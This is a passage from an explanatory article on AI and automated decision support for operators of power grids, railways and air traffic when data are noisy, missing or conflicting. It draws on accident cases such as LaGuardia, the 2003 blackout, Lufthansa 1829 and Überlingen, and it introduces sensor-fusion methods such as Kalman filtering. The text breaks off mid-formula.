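# AI decision support for operators of real-time systems when information is noisy, incomplete or conflicting

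## What is decision support for an operator, and what makes its information unreliable?

Power grids, railways, airspace and process plants run largely under automatic control. Operators are the people responsible for supervising these systems as they run, and they can intervene when necessary. A decision support system is software that interprets data about the running system and warns the operator or recommends actions, which the operator can accept or reject. Alarms and forecasts are the simplest kind. Developers now also use machine learning to build tools that search through many possible actions and suggest a few to the operator.

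In a real-time system, a correct decision made too late counts as a failure. The deadline can be long or short. A railway dispatcher with an hour to reroute a freight train works in real time, as does a pilot with twenty seconds to make a decision. Both may have to decide when their data are imprecise, missing, out of date or contradictory.

### From measurement to action in a grid control room

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a storm has knocked out a high-voltage line, and the power it carried has moved onto neighbouring lines. Sensors on one of these, line A, measure the current and send the value to the control room of the transmission system operator, the company that runs the region's high-voltage grid. Software there combines the value with readings from the rest of the grid and compares each line's load with its limit. It shows line A at 108 percent of its limit. An overloaded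 line heats up and expands, and if nobody reduces its load in time, protective equipment disconnects it automatically.

At 14:02 the tool raises an alarm. It simulates possible remedies and displays two. The operator can switch the connections at a substation so that some of the power takes another route, or have one power station produce less and another more. The operator compares the predicted effects, chooses to switch the connections and confirms. The switches move, the sensors measure the new currents, and line A drops to 91 percent on the screen.

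*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes much the same loop for an AI assistant. The software proposes actions and projects their consequences, the operator confirms one, and the resulting state of the grid goes back into the software and onto the display. The design leaves the final decision to the operator so that humans keep control and remain accountable.

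Most real control rooms are less tidy than this. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) described overcrowded workplaces with many screens, fragmented data and operators at the limit of what they could take in. The tools of the time solved one snapshot of the grid at a time, so operators had to work out the later consequences of an action themselves. In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) found that grid engineers had good simulators but still few automated assistants. The engineers thought up remedies from experience and tested them by simulation.

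One exception is GridOptions, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes as one of the first AI-based decision support tools in a grid control room. It looks up to 24 hours ahead for overloaded lines and offers several plans with their advantages and disadvantages, instead of a single recommendation. According to the paper, the tool still needed a way to quantify uncertainty, and this is a serious gap because the plans depend on forecasts.

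### The four jobs a tool can do

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four jobs: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each job to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. For line A, the sensors gathered data without human help, and the software did nearly all the interpreting. The tool and the operator shared the choice between remedies, and the switches moved only after the operator approved.

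The separation matters because operators can catch mistakes more easily in some jobs than in others. Atoyan, Robert and Duquet (2011) make this point in *Uncertainties in complex dynamic environments*, drawing on earlier experiments. When a tool only gathers data, operators can still see the raw readings and divide their attention between them and the tool. But they can observe a tool carrying out actions only when they are already relying on it to act. An operator who distrusts the 108 percent can look at the meter, but a wrong switching order that the software has executed has already changed the grid.

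Atoyan and colleagues also reproduce an older ten-step scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, which runs from "human does it all" to a computer that acts entirely on its own. At level five the computer executes an action if the human approves, and at level six it executes the action unless the human vetoes it. If the operator is busy on the telephone and does not respond, the action is blocked at level five but goes ahead at level six. Decision support as the term is used here clearly includes the approval rule. A veto scheme is a borderline case, because the right to reject an action is useful only to the extent that the operator has the time and attention to use it.

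### Supervisory control and situation awareness

The decision support tool is separate from the automation that the operator supervises. In that automation, protective relays disconnect lines and controllers hold voltage and frequency steady without human approval. Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, called the human role supervisory control. People give a computer instructions from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer runs the control loop through its own sensors and actuators.

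A text published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides supervision into six functions: planning, programming the automation, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. In the example, the operator's colleagues planned for the storm and set the controllers beforehand, and the tool helped with monitoring, diagnosis and the choice of intervention. The list does not specify how much of each function a person should keep. According to the same text, it is "still difficult to understand the proper human role in each different context".

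To supervise a system, an operator has to know what is going on, which researchers call situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes the usual definition, by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. An operator who has seen the figure of 108 percent has reached the first level. Reaching the second means understanding that the load came from the line the storm knocked out, and reaching the third means foreseeing that line A will disconnect within minutes and push its own load onto the lines around it. A tool can display the information for all three levels and still leave the operator with only the first, especially after hours of watching automation that needed no help, because people are poor at long stretches of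 pure monitoring.

Critics have called the concept circular because investigators infer from an operator's wrong action that the operator had lost awareness, then use the lost awareness to explain the action. This criticism is fair for some accident analysis, but weaker for experiments in which researchers freeze a simulation and ask operators what the line's load is and where it is heading. The operators' answers provide a measure of awareness that does not depend on their actions.

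### How information goes wrong

Noisy information scatters around the true value or is consistently too high or too low. Suppose line A carries 1,000 amperes. If a meter shows 985, 1,012, 996 and 1,007 in turn, its readings are scattered, but their average is exactly right. A meter that shows 960 every time has a bias, which averaging cannot remove, even though its steady readings make it look more dependable.

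Information is incomplete when relevant facts are missing, delayed or never measured. A railway dispatcher may know that a signal has failed but not how long the repair will take, even though every new timetable depends on the repair time. Mussi and colleagues list signal malfunctions and works of unpredictable duration among the railways' main sources of uncertainty.

Information conflicts when two or more sources cannot all be right within their stated errors. Say two meters on line A are each accurate to within 20 amperes. If they show 1,000 and 1,030, they do not conflict, because any true value from 1,010 to 1,020 would be consistent with both. If they show 1,000 and 1,090, at least one of them is off by more than its stated error, and the operator cannot tell which from the two readings alone.

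Stale data are a form of incomplete information that is easy to miss, because the screen still shows a number. An aircraft at 450 knots covers an eighth of a nautical mile every second, so a position twelve seconds old is one and a half nautical miles behind the aircraft, even if the radar measured it perfectly.

Falsified data differ from all of these because someone has chosen the error. An attacker with access to a substation's communications could report line A at 80 percent while it overheats, and adjust the neighbouring readings to match. Ordinary cross-checks look for values that disagree, so they are weakest when an attacker has made the values agree. Leyli-abadi and colleagues ask that AI systems in critical infrastructure be able to prevent, withstand and recover from attacks, and that developers work on this during training and testing.

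Both poor measurement and later processing can make information unreliable. Atoyan and colleagues point out that processing can lose precision, and that combining sources can create uncertainty that was not in the original data. In their military example, a system merges its sensor reports and displays a 40 percent chance that an aircraft is hostile and a 60 percent chance that it is friendly, although no single sensor reported those figures. The operator then has to decide what to do with numbers whose origin may be hard to trace. Atoyan and colleagues also distinguish the uncertainty in a system from the uncertainty in the operator's mind. The two need not match, because an operator can be sure of a poor estimate or doubt a good one.

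In all these kinds, uncertainty can come from chance variation (aleatory uncertainty) or from lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). The wind will gust over the next ten minutes, and no one can find out now exactly how. A circuit breaker, however, is either open or closed at this moment, and if its status signal has failed, a technician on site can look. A display might show "70 percent" in both cases, but the sensible responses differ. The operator needs a safety margin for chance variation, but when knowledge is missing, it may be worth checking. The boundary moves somewhat as methods improve, since a better weather model can predict some of what looked like chance.

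### What a deadline changes

Gathering more information takes time, which the operator of a real-time system may not have. Mussi and colleagues express this limit as the Last Time To Decide, which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect (its lead time).

In the line A example, the alarm comes at 14:02. If the protective equipment will disconnect the line at 14:20, the operator has until 14:17 to decide on switching at the substation, which takes 3 minutes, and until 14:08 to decide on changing the output of two power stations, which takes 12 minutes. The operator suspects the meter and calls a field crew, who need 7 minutes to check it. At 14:09 the crew reports that the reading was right. There is still time for the switching, but not for changing the power stations' output. If the substation's switches then turn out to be in a cooldown period and can't move in time,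 the operator has lost the only remedy that would have worked by waiting for the check.

The call may still have been a good idea, because if the meter had been wrong, the operator would have avoided disturbing the grid needlessly. But making the call meant losing an option, and the operator had to weigh that loss before knowing the result. In the example, the minutes are spent on people reading, phoning and doubting. Computing adds little to the delay. The assistant in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* produced its recommendations in under three seconds.

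A worse problem is that the deadline itself depends on the doubtful data. If the meter reads low, line A is hotter than the software calculates and will disconnect before 14:20. The operator therefore has less time than expected to check the meter when checking it matters most.

The operator can also do nothing, but if 14:17 passes without action, line A disconnects and its load moves elsewhere. Leyli-abadi and colleagues warn that overloads of this kind can set off cascading failures and end in a large blackout. Waiting is sometimes right because its likely consequences compare well with those of acting, for instance when the storm is passing and demand is about to fall. Operators can relieve some of the pressure by acting earlier. Mussi and colleagues distinguish preventive actions, planned in advance, from remedial ones, taken in real time. Preventive actions rely on forecasts, which are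 less certain than later measurements, but they can include slow measures that would no longer be possible in real time.

### How long operators have

AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for running power grids, railways and air traffic, provides the most direct comparison between sectors. It produced both the framework of Leyli-abadi and colleagues and the article by Mussi and colleagues. CORDIS, the EU's research portal, reports that the project has demonstrated its framework in all three sectors.

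The framework describes three different workplaces. In the power grid, groups of operators manage overloaded lines through sequences of decisions, and weather-dependent generation and measurement errors create uncertainty. Railway dispatchers reschedule and reroute trains in dense mixed traffic, and already have traffic management systems with varying degrees of automation. Air traffic management is still centred on people, who are ultimately responsible for safety, and controllers' ability to monitor aircraft is the main limit on how many an airspace can take. Despite these differences, the project found strong similarities in how decisions are made, especially between railways and air traffic.

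| Setting | Typical decision | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Relieve an overloaded line | Several hours down to a few minutes |
| Railway | Change a train's speed, path or platform | Minutes in an emergency; up to a few hours for short-term adjustments |
| Air traffic management | Split or merge sectors of airspace, reroute flights | One to two hours for foreseeable events; minutes for sudden ones |
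| Airborne collision avoidance | Climb or descend | Well under a minute |

The grid range comes from *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, and the railway and air traffic ranges come from Mussi and colleagues, who developed their scenarios with the companies that run these networks. These ranges are practitioners' descriptions and give orders of magnitude, not measured response times. They also depend on the task. Mussi and colleagues use "pre-tactical" for air traffic decisions up to an hour or two ahead, while Leyli-abadi and colleagues use it for planning that starts days before a flight.

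The air traffic figures concern the management of sectors and flows. Keeping two aircraft apart can be far more urgent. When everything else has failed, equipment on board issues an instruction to climb or descend. The pilot then has only seconds to act and cannot call anyone to check a sensor, so the equipment must do any necessary checks before it issues the instruction.

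## How has bad information misled operators and their tools?

Equipment that has to check its own data can check it badly, or stop working without anyone noticing. Official investigators have reconstructed four cases in enough detail to compare what was true with what the tool received, what it displayed and what the operator could still have done. The tools were conventional programs that followed fixed rules, not AI. But an AI tool would depend on the same sensors, so the cases are a fair guide to the problems it would have to handle.

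### A fire truck on the runway at LaGuardia

Shortly before midnight on March 22, 2026, a regional jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died, and 39 people went to the hospital. The same controller had cleared the jet to land and, two minutes later, cleared the truck and six other emergency vehicles to cross.

LaGuardia's surveillance system, ASDE-X, combines radar, transponder signals and position broadcasts into one picture of the airport surface. It displays aircraft and vehicles in the tower and should sound an alert when two of them are about to meet on a runway. That night it gave no alert. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), none of the seven vehicles carried a transponder, so the system had to find them by radar alone. They were close together, and their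 radar echoes kept merging and separating. ASDE-X could not form a high-confidence track of any of them and displayed only two targets. Without a track for the truck, it could not compare the truck's path with the jet's. Technicians had done the system's weekly maintenance the day before.

The airport also has red lights in its taxiways that warn traffic not to enter a runway. ASDE-X turns these on too, but it only needs to track the approaching airplane to do so. It was tracking the jet well, so the lights came on while the truck was still stopped and stayed on until the truck reached the runway's edge. They went out then because the system turns them off two to three seconds before an airplane reaches each crossing.

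| Time | Before impact | Jet | Truck | Tower and lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:35:07 | 137 s | About 5 miles out | At the fire station | Controller clears the jet to land |
| 23:36:51 | 33 s | 1.2 nautical miles from the crossing | Stopped 460 feet from the runway | Red lights come on |
| 23:37:04 | 20 s | 4,400 feet away, 130 feet up | Stopped | Controller clears the truck to cross |
| 23:37:07 | 17 s | 3,700 feet away | Starts to move | Lights red |
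| 23:37:12 | 12 s | 2,550 feet away, 30 feet up | Speeding up | Controller instructs another airplane, then tells the truck to stop |
| 23:37:17 | 7 s | Main wheels touch down | Past the hold line at 24 mph | Lights red |
| 23:37:20 | 4 s | Braking | Just over 100 feet from the runway at 29 mph | Controller again tells the truck to stop |
| 23:37:21 | 3 s | Braking | Almost at the runway's edge | Red lights go out |
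| 23:37:24 | 0 s | About 90 knots | On the runway | |

The times are the NTSB's, and the countdown follows from its estimate that the collision came about two seconds after 23:37:22.

The first call to stop was the best remaining chance to avoid a collision. About a second before it, the truck was 410 feet from the runway and moving at only 10 knots, so it had plenty of room to stop. But the firefighter who operates the truck's water turret told investigators that he heard "stop stop stop" without knowing whom it was for. He understood only when he heard the truck's call sign, and then noticed that they were already on the runway. At the second call, the truck was about two and a half seconds from the runway's edge. A tablet in the cab showed the crew nearby traffic and could warn them that they were approaching a runway, but it could not predict a collision. The NTSB's timeline contains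 no instruction to the jet to abandon its landing.

The missing alert could have given the controller a few extra seconds at most. Until 23:37:07 the truck was standing still at a safe distance, so even a perfect tracker would have had no collision to predict, and the controller spotted the danger unaided a little over five seconds later. Those seconds might have been enough, given how slowly the truck was moving, but the alert would have come after the original mistake. The controller had apparently lost track of the jet, although ASDE-X was showing it.

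The controllers' workload makes that easier to understand. Two were on duty, the standard number for that shift. One was coordinating the response to an emergency on another airplane, where the fire trucks were headed, so the other was transmitting on both the ground and runway frequencies. Flight delays had pushed traffic after 10 p.m. to more than double the scheduled level, and a dozen flights had landed since 11, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *LaGuardia firefighter heard ‘stop, stop, stop’ before deadly crash*. Another transmission had also drowned out the fire crews' first call to the tower, adding delay. In the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Fire truck in LaGuardia crash lacked equipment*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy cautioned against blaming the controllers for distraction in a "heavy workload environment".

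Staffing became an issue again in August. ABC News' *FAA looking to fire LaGuardia air traffic controllers after deadly March collision* (2026) cites sources who said the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to dismiss two other controllers, who had allegedly gone home about an hour early on the night of the collision. It is unclear how much difference it would have made if they had stayed.

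The cause of the collision is officially undetermined. The NTSB's case page, *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026), has only the preliminary report, and in August ABC News expected the final one in 12 to 24 months. The gap in the data was already known, however, and the FAA had encouraged airports to put transponders on fire trucks (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB Cites LaGuardia’s Runway Safety System in Collision That Killed 2 Pilots*). A bipartisan Senate bill would now direct the agency to review vehicle operations, driver training and safety technology at airports (Walsh, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Targets Airport Surface Safety*).

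### The blackout of August 2003

At LaGuardia the tool was running but lacked data. On August 14, 2003, two tools for monitoring the power grid of the American Midwest stopped working altogether, and the people who relied on them carried on as usual. By evening about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power.

The first tool was a state estimator, a program that calculates the condition of the whole grid from scattered measurements. It was run by MISO, which oversaw the reliability of the region's grid. According to the official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, inaccurate input data made the estimator ineffective from 12:15. An analyst fixed the error but forgot to switch the program's automatic runs back on.

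The second tool was the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. IT World Canada describes it as a key program that gave operators visible and audible signs of events on the grid. It failed shortly after 14:14, and FirstEnergy did not restore it until after the blackout. There was no message about the failure, and the alarm display stopped changing, as it might have on an uneventful afternoon.

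For 51 minutes this did no harm. The Task Force simulated the eastern grid as it was at 15:05, just before FirstEnergy lost the 345-kilovolt Harding–Chamberlin line. The simulation included more than 57,000 transmission lines, and the Task Force checked it against measurements recorded at over 1,500 places. It then tested more than 800 possible failures, and none would have pushed a line or a voltage past its limit. After the Harding–Chamberlin line was lost, either of two further failures from the list would have overloaded several lines at once.

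More lines then failed because they touched trees that had grown too tall beneath them. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* summarises the investigators' interim findings that the failed alarm left the operators unaware that three high-voltage lines were out of service, and that they "took no action" that might have contained the problem.

FirstEnergy's operators did have other evidence. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant on Lake Erie telephoned them at 15:36 to ask about voltage spikes, and again at 15:42, saying, "I'm still getting a lot of voltage spikes and swings on the generator". The plant was close to disconnecting itself. A call like this can sound like one plant's local problem when the alarm screen is quiet, but it would have been among the best information available to anyone who knew the screen had stopped working.

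By about 15:46 FirstEnergy, MISO and their neighbours had begun to realise the system was in danger. According to the Task Force, only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might still have averted the blackout, and even that may have come too late, but nobody tried it. The operators may have passed their deadline, the Last Time To Decide, before they knew they had a decision to make.

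NERC, the council then responsible for reliability standards on the North American grid, puts some of the blame on FirstEnergy's operators in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). They took more than 90 minutes to suspect the alarm software, although no new alarm had arrived in that time. Had they known it had failed, they could have warned MISO and the neighbouring utilities to watch FirstEnergy's lines more closely. The criticism is fair but demanding, because it is hard to notice that something has not happened, even with no other work to do.

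The two tools did not start the blackout. FirstEnergy had let the trees grow, and the Task Force found that it was running its system at the edge of the reliability standards, with no plan that investigators could find for the sudden loss of the Perry plant. The silent alarm deprived the operators of time to respond. It is doubtful that they would have used that time well, since the Task Force also concluded that FirstEnergy had not adequately trained them to recognise and handle an emergency.

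### Lufthansa flight 1829

On November 5, 2014, an Airbus A321 flying from Bilbao to Munich with 109 people on board pitched down and lost about 4,000 feet despite the co-pilot's efforts. Faulty information caused nearly everything that went wrong.

Three vanes on the outside of the aircraft measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If the angle gets too large, the wing stalls and stops producing enough lift. To prevent a stall, the flight computers push the nose down when the angle passes a limit, and the pilots cannot completely override this function. This automation acts by itself, which makes it more powerful than a decision support tool.

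According to the interim report by the German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation (BFU, 2015), the plane took off in rain. Eight minutes later, during the climb, the first vane stuck at 4.2 degrees, and a minute after that the second stuck at 4.6 degrees. Only the third still moved with the airflow. The computers compare each reading with the average of all three and reject any that is too far from it. If they have not rejected the first two, they use only those for further calculations. Because the two stuck vanes gave nearly the same reading, the computers could not distinguish them from working vanes that agreed.

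The false readings were harmless at first because they lay below the limit, but the limit falls as the aircraft flies faster. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot at 08:03:52, the limit was down to 4.2 degrees and the computers were using an angle of 4.5, so they commanded the nose down. The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three quarters of the way back, but the plane still descended at 4,000 feet a minute. After about 45 seconds he said it was hardly responding. The captain took over, pulled the stick all the way back and levelled the plane at about 27,000 feet.

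During the dive, at 08:04:54, the computers did reject a sensor. They rejected the third one, because its reading differed from the other two.

After that the crew had time, as long as a pilot kept pulling on the stick. They confirmed their airspeed from the plane's pitch and engine power, then searched the emergency handbook and found no procedure that fitted. They exchanged text messages with Lufthansa's technicians on the ground. The aircraft's fault message named the third sensor, and the technicians first suggested switching off the unit that processed its data if necessary. The crew tried this at 08:36, but it changed nothing, and they switched the unit back on. People had wrongly treated the third sensor as faulty, as the computers had, and for much the same reason.

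After looking at the readings themselves, the technicians wrote at 08:52 that the first two vanes might be frozen. They later added that switching off only the second unit might be enough. The crew switched it off at 08:59. That left the computers with one accepted source, so they switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The nose-down command stopped, the autopilot worked again, and the plane landed safely in Munich 50 minutes later.

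A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause disables several supposedly independent sources. In this case the cause was probably ice. The manufacturer's analysis attributes the stuck vanes to freezing at an outside temperature of minus 35 degrees Celsius, although a later examination found no contamination or defect that would explain it. Vanes had frozen before, on an XL Airways Germany Airbus A320 that crashed on a test flight in November 2008. Flight Safety Foundation recounts that water had entered two of its vanes when workers rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, and froze at altitude. The bad sensors were only part of that accident. Albright's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* adds that the crew had neither formal training nor a set procedure for the test, and improvised it at low height.

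A month after the Lufthansa incident, Airbus told airlines that if it happened again, pilots should disable the protection by switching off two of the three units. The European Aviation Safety Agency made the procedure mandatory the next day. Airbus also warned that in some conditions even pulling the stick fully back might not stop the descent.

### Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, under air traffic control from Zurich. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that reads the transponders of nearby aircraft. When two such aircraft are about to collide, their TCAS units coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

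The controller in Zurich was alone and was also using a second screen to guide a late arrival to another airport. RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002* adds that the centre's conflict alert, which should have warned him early, was not working. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the two aircraft converging but could not get through to Zurich.

At 21:34:42 TCAS issued a traffic alert in both cockpits. Seven seconds later the controller, who had now seen the problem himself, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. At 21:34:56 the Tupolev's TCAS issued a command to climb. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the Boeing's crew received a TCAS command to descend at the same moment and followed it.

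Thirty-six seconds before a Tupolev and a Boeing collided, the Tupolev's crew had two opposite orders. One crew member pointed out that TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, was telling them to climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. They kept descending. The controller had no display of TCAS instructions to either crew, so he did not know that his order contradicted one. When the Boeing's crew radioed that they were descending on a TCAS instruction, he did not take in the message. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board the two planes (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004).

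The danger was real this time, although the controller told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left. The controller's instruction to descend and TCAS's instruction to climb would each probably have worked without the other. The Tupolev could have passed below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level, and it would have passed above if both crews had followed TCAS. The instructions failed in combination, and better sensors would not have fixed that.

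TCAS worked largely as its designers intended, and it contributed to the collision mostly through the rules around it. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators criticised Skyguide, the Swiss company that ran the Zurich centre, more than anyone else. The company accepted that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly. The investigators also found that international rules on responding to TCAS were ambiguous, so national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. According to the investigators' report, as quoted by FlightGlobal, TCAS allows "only one procedure" after it issues an instruction, which is to follow it. Such a system protects two aircraft only if both crews know the rule and obey it. TCAS uses fixed logic, and its successor, ACAS X, calculates its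 advice differently, but a crew can still receive that advice together with a contrary order from the ground.

### Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation

Nobody meant to mislead the crews or controllers in these four cases, but people now often interfere with satellite navigation deliberately. Signals from GPS and similar satellites are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them out with radio noise, and the receiver loses its position. A spoofer broadcasts counterfeit signals. If the receiver accepts them, it calculates a wrong position or time that may look normal.

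Much of the interference comes from armed forces trying to throw off drones and missiles, and it also affects civil aircraft nearby. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, reported in June 2025 that losses of GPS signal had risen by 220 percent between 2021 and 2024. Sweden's transport agency received 55 reports of interference in 2023 and 733 between January and late August 2025. Both figures measure disturbances, and nearly all the affected flights landed normally. The Swedish figure also depends on how diligently pilots report interference.

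Jamming is easier for an operator to handle than spoofing. The position disappears or a warning appears, and the crew can switch to ground-based radio beacons or ask a controller for headings. Spoofing may not trigger any warning. A pilot may first notice it when the map shifts, the clock jumps or the ground-proximity system gives a false warning to climb over flat country. Pilots who have had several false ground-proximity warnings may also hesitate at a real one.

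One false position can reach several displays. Many aircraft broadcast the position that their own satellite receiver calculates, and controllers' systems such as ASDE-X take in those broadcasts. If a spoofer feeds the receiver false signals, the pilot's map and the broadcast to the ground will give the same wrong position. A controller who compares the broadcast with radar has a good chance of catching the error, because radar measures the aircraft's position independently of the satellites. The pilot's own report of the satellite position is almost no help, because it comes from the same receiver.

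### Five failure patterns

| Pattern | Clearest example | What the operator sees | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing source | LaGuardia | An incomplete picture and no alert | A mark on the display where the system cannot track reliably |
| Silent tool failure | 2003 blackout | An apparently quiet afternoon | A regular test signal whose absence sets off a separate alarm |
| Agreement in error | Lufthansa 1829 | Matching readings, and a fault message about the good sensor | A measurement of a different kind |
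| Contradictory advice | Überlingen | Two clear instructions | A link that shows each adviser what the other has ordered |
| Deception | Satellite spoofing | A plausible position | A source that the attacker does not control |

A missing source and a silent tool failure can look the same to an operator, because no alarm sounds in either case, but they need different remedies. A test signal would have exposed FirstEnergy's dead alarm software within minutes, but it would have shown that ASDE-X was working. The tower lacked an indication that the system could not predict conflicts for those vehicles.

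Trusting the majority of sources can mislead operators and their tools when several sources share the same error or when an attacker falsifies them. A fourth vane of the same design, mounted in the same cold air, might well have frozen with the first two and made the wrong reading seem even more reliable. Unlike ice, an attacker can adapt by learning which cross-check a system uses and trying to falsify that source as well.

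Contradictory advice is the only one of these patterns that can occur when all the data are correct. Showing the controller what TCAS has ordered would help, but the crew has only half a minute to act, so it needs to know beforehand whether to follow TCAS or the controller.

Real accidents combine these patterns. The crew of the LaGuardia truck also had contradictory advice, because a controller had given them permission to cross while a row of red lights was lit in front of them. At Überlingen, the contradiction arose only because the ground alert was out of service and the controller noticed the conflict so late.

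Better software could have helped with some of this. The first vane on the Lufthansa flight read the same angle for seven minutes while the plane climbed and changed speed, which a working vane would hardly do. A program that checked each sensor's history, as well as comparing the three at each moment, could have flagged the two that agreed as suspect. Airlines had the recordings to look for this. After the incident, several sources gave BFU analyses of how often single sensors had delivered implausibly constant values on past flights. No such analysis could have located the trucks at LaGuardia, because the signal that would have distinguished them was never sent.

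## How can conflicting readings be combined into one estimate?

When several signals disagree, software has to combine them into one estimate of the system's state before it can warn the operator or recommend an action. Engineers call this sensor fusion. Most standard methods are refined forms of averaging. They work very well when the sensors' errors are random and unrelated, but when the errors have a common cause, the methods can produce a badly wrong estimate and assign it high confidence.

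### Weighting readings by their precision

Suppose two meters on line A read 1,000 and 1,030 amperes. The standard deviation of a meter's errors, which is roughly their typical size, is 10 amperes for the first meter and 20 for the second. A plain average of 1,015 would treat the meters as equally good. Inverse-variance weighting instead gives each reading a weight of one divided by its variance, the square of the standard deviation:

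x = (z₁/σ₁² + z₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

σ² = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the readings, σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations, x the combined estimate and σ its standard deviation. The weights are 1/100 and 1/400, so the more precise meter counts four times as much as the other. The estimate is 1,006 amperes, with a standard deviation of about 8.9 amperes.

The combined estimate is more precise than either meter's reading alone. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) show in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook based on courses at Stanford, that this is always true when the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, so even a poor second sensor helps a little.

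But the formula for σ does not include the readings, so if the second meter had shown 1,300, the estimate would be 1,060 and its stated standard deviation would still be 8.9. The formula is valid only if both meters work as specified, so software has to check separately whether they disagree.

### Predicting and correcting

Readings also arrive one after another, and the older ones are still informative. The Kalman filter, an algorithm engineers have used since the 1960s, carries an estimate m and its variance P from one moment to the next. Together, m and P represent a simple belief state, which is the set of probabilities a system assigns to the possible states of the world given the evidence so far. The filter alternates between two steps.

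Predict:

m⁻ = a·m + b·u

P⁻ = a²·P + Q

Correct:

K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R)

new m = m⁻ + K·(z − m⁻)

new P = (1 − K)·P⁻

In the prediction, m⁻ and P⁻ are the predicted value and its variance. The number a describes how the quantity changes on its own, u is a known outside influence, b is the size of its effect, and Q is the variance added to allow for error in the prediction. In the correction, z is the new reading and R is the variance of its error. The gain, K, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the reading moves the estimate.

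Suppose the estimate for line A is 1,000 amperes with a variance of 64. A planned change at a power station should add 10 amperes in the next minute, and uncertainty about its effect adds 36 to the variance. The prediction is 1,010 amperes with a variance of 100. The meter with a standard deviation of 20 then reads 1,030. K is 100/(100 + 400), or 0.2, so the filter moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards the reading, to 1,014, and the variance falls to 80. Inverse-variance weighting gives the same result if the prediction is included as one more sensor reading.

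Real filters track many quantities at once. The variance then becomes a covariance matrix, a table that also records how errors in different quantities are related, so a reading of one quantity can correct another. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that measures its position and acceleration, from which the filter works out its speed. But some quantities cannot be inferred from the available readings. *State Estimation* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle with no motion sensor, whose speed no method can infer, and contrasts it with a vehicle whose speed is only uncertain because its speedometer is imperfect.

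The filter must also match each reading to the time the sensor took it, which may be well before it arrived. In another example from Gammelli and colleagues, a filter runs 200 times a second and some satellite positions arrive 300 milliseconds late. If the filter treats these as current, the estimate jumps. To avoid this, the filter keeps a second of history, inserts the late reading at the time it was taken and recalculates everything after it.

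### Rejecting a reading that is too far from the prediction

A prediction gives the software something to check each reading against. The usual test compares the squared gap with the variance one would expect it to have:

d² = (z − m⁻)² / (P⁻ + R)

If the filter's assumptions hold, d² exceeds 3.84 only 5 percent of the time. That threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution, which describes sums of squared random errors. The reading of 1,030 gives 20²/500, or 0.8, and passes. A reading of 1,090 would give 80²/500, or 12.8, and the filter would discard it.

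Gammelli and colleagues also describe less drastic alternatives to discarding readings. When rain makes a camera fail the test repeatedly, the filter can raise that camera's R so that its readings count for less, then lower R again once the weather clears. If a sensor reads consistently high, the filter can estimate the bias as an additional unknown.

The test can reject correct readings because it assumes the prediction is right. If a neighbouring line disconnects and shifts 80 amperes onto line A within a second, the reading of 1,090 is correct, but the filter discards it just when the operator most needs it. A sensible design therefore treats a run of rejections, especially from several sensors, as a sign that the prediction may be wrong. The test can also accept wrong readings from a meter that drifts slowly. If the meter's error grows by half an ampere a minute, its readings may never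 differ enough from the prediction to be rejected, because each accepted reading moves the next prediction in the same direction.

### Three gauges and two faults

Without a prediction, the software can only compare the sensors with each other. Three gauges measure the pressure in a vessel, each with a standard deviation of 2, and they read 100, 102 and 130. The weights are equal, so the estimate is the mean, 110.7, which is far from all three readings. The squared-error statistic measures how badly they fit it:

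J = Σ (zᵢ − x)² / σᵢ²

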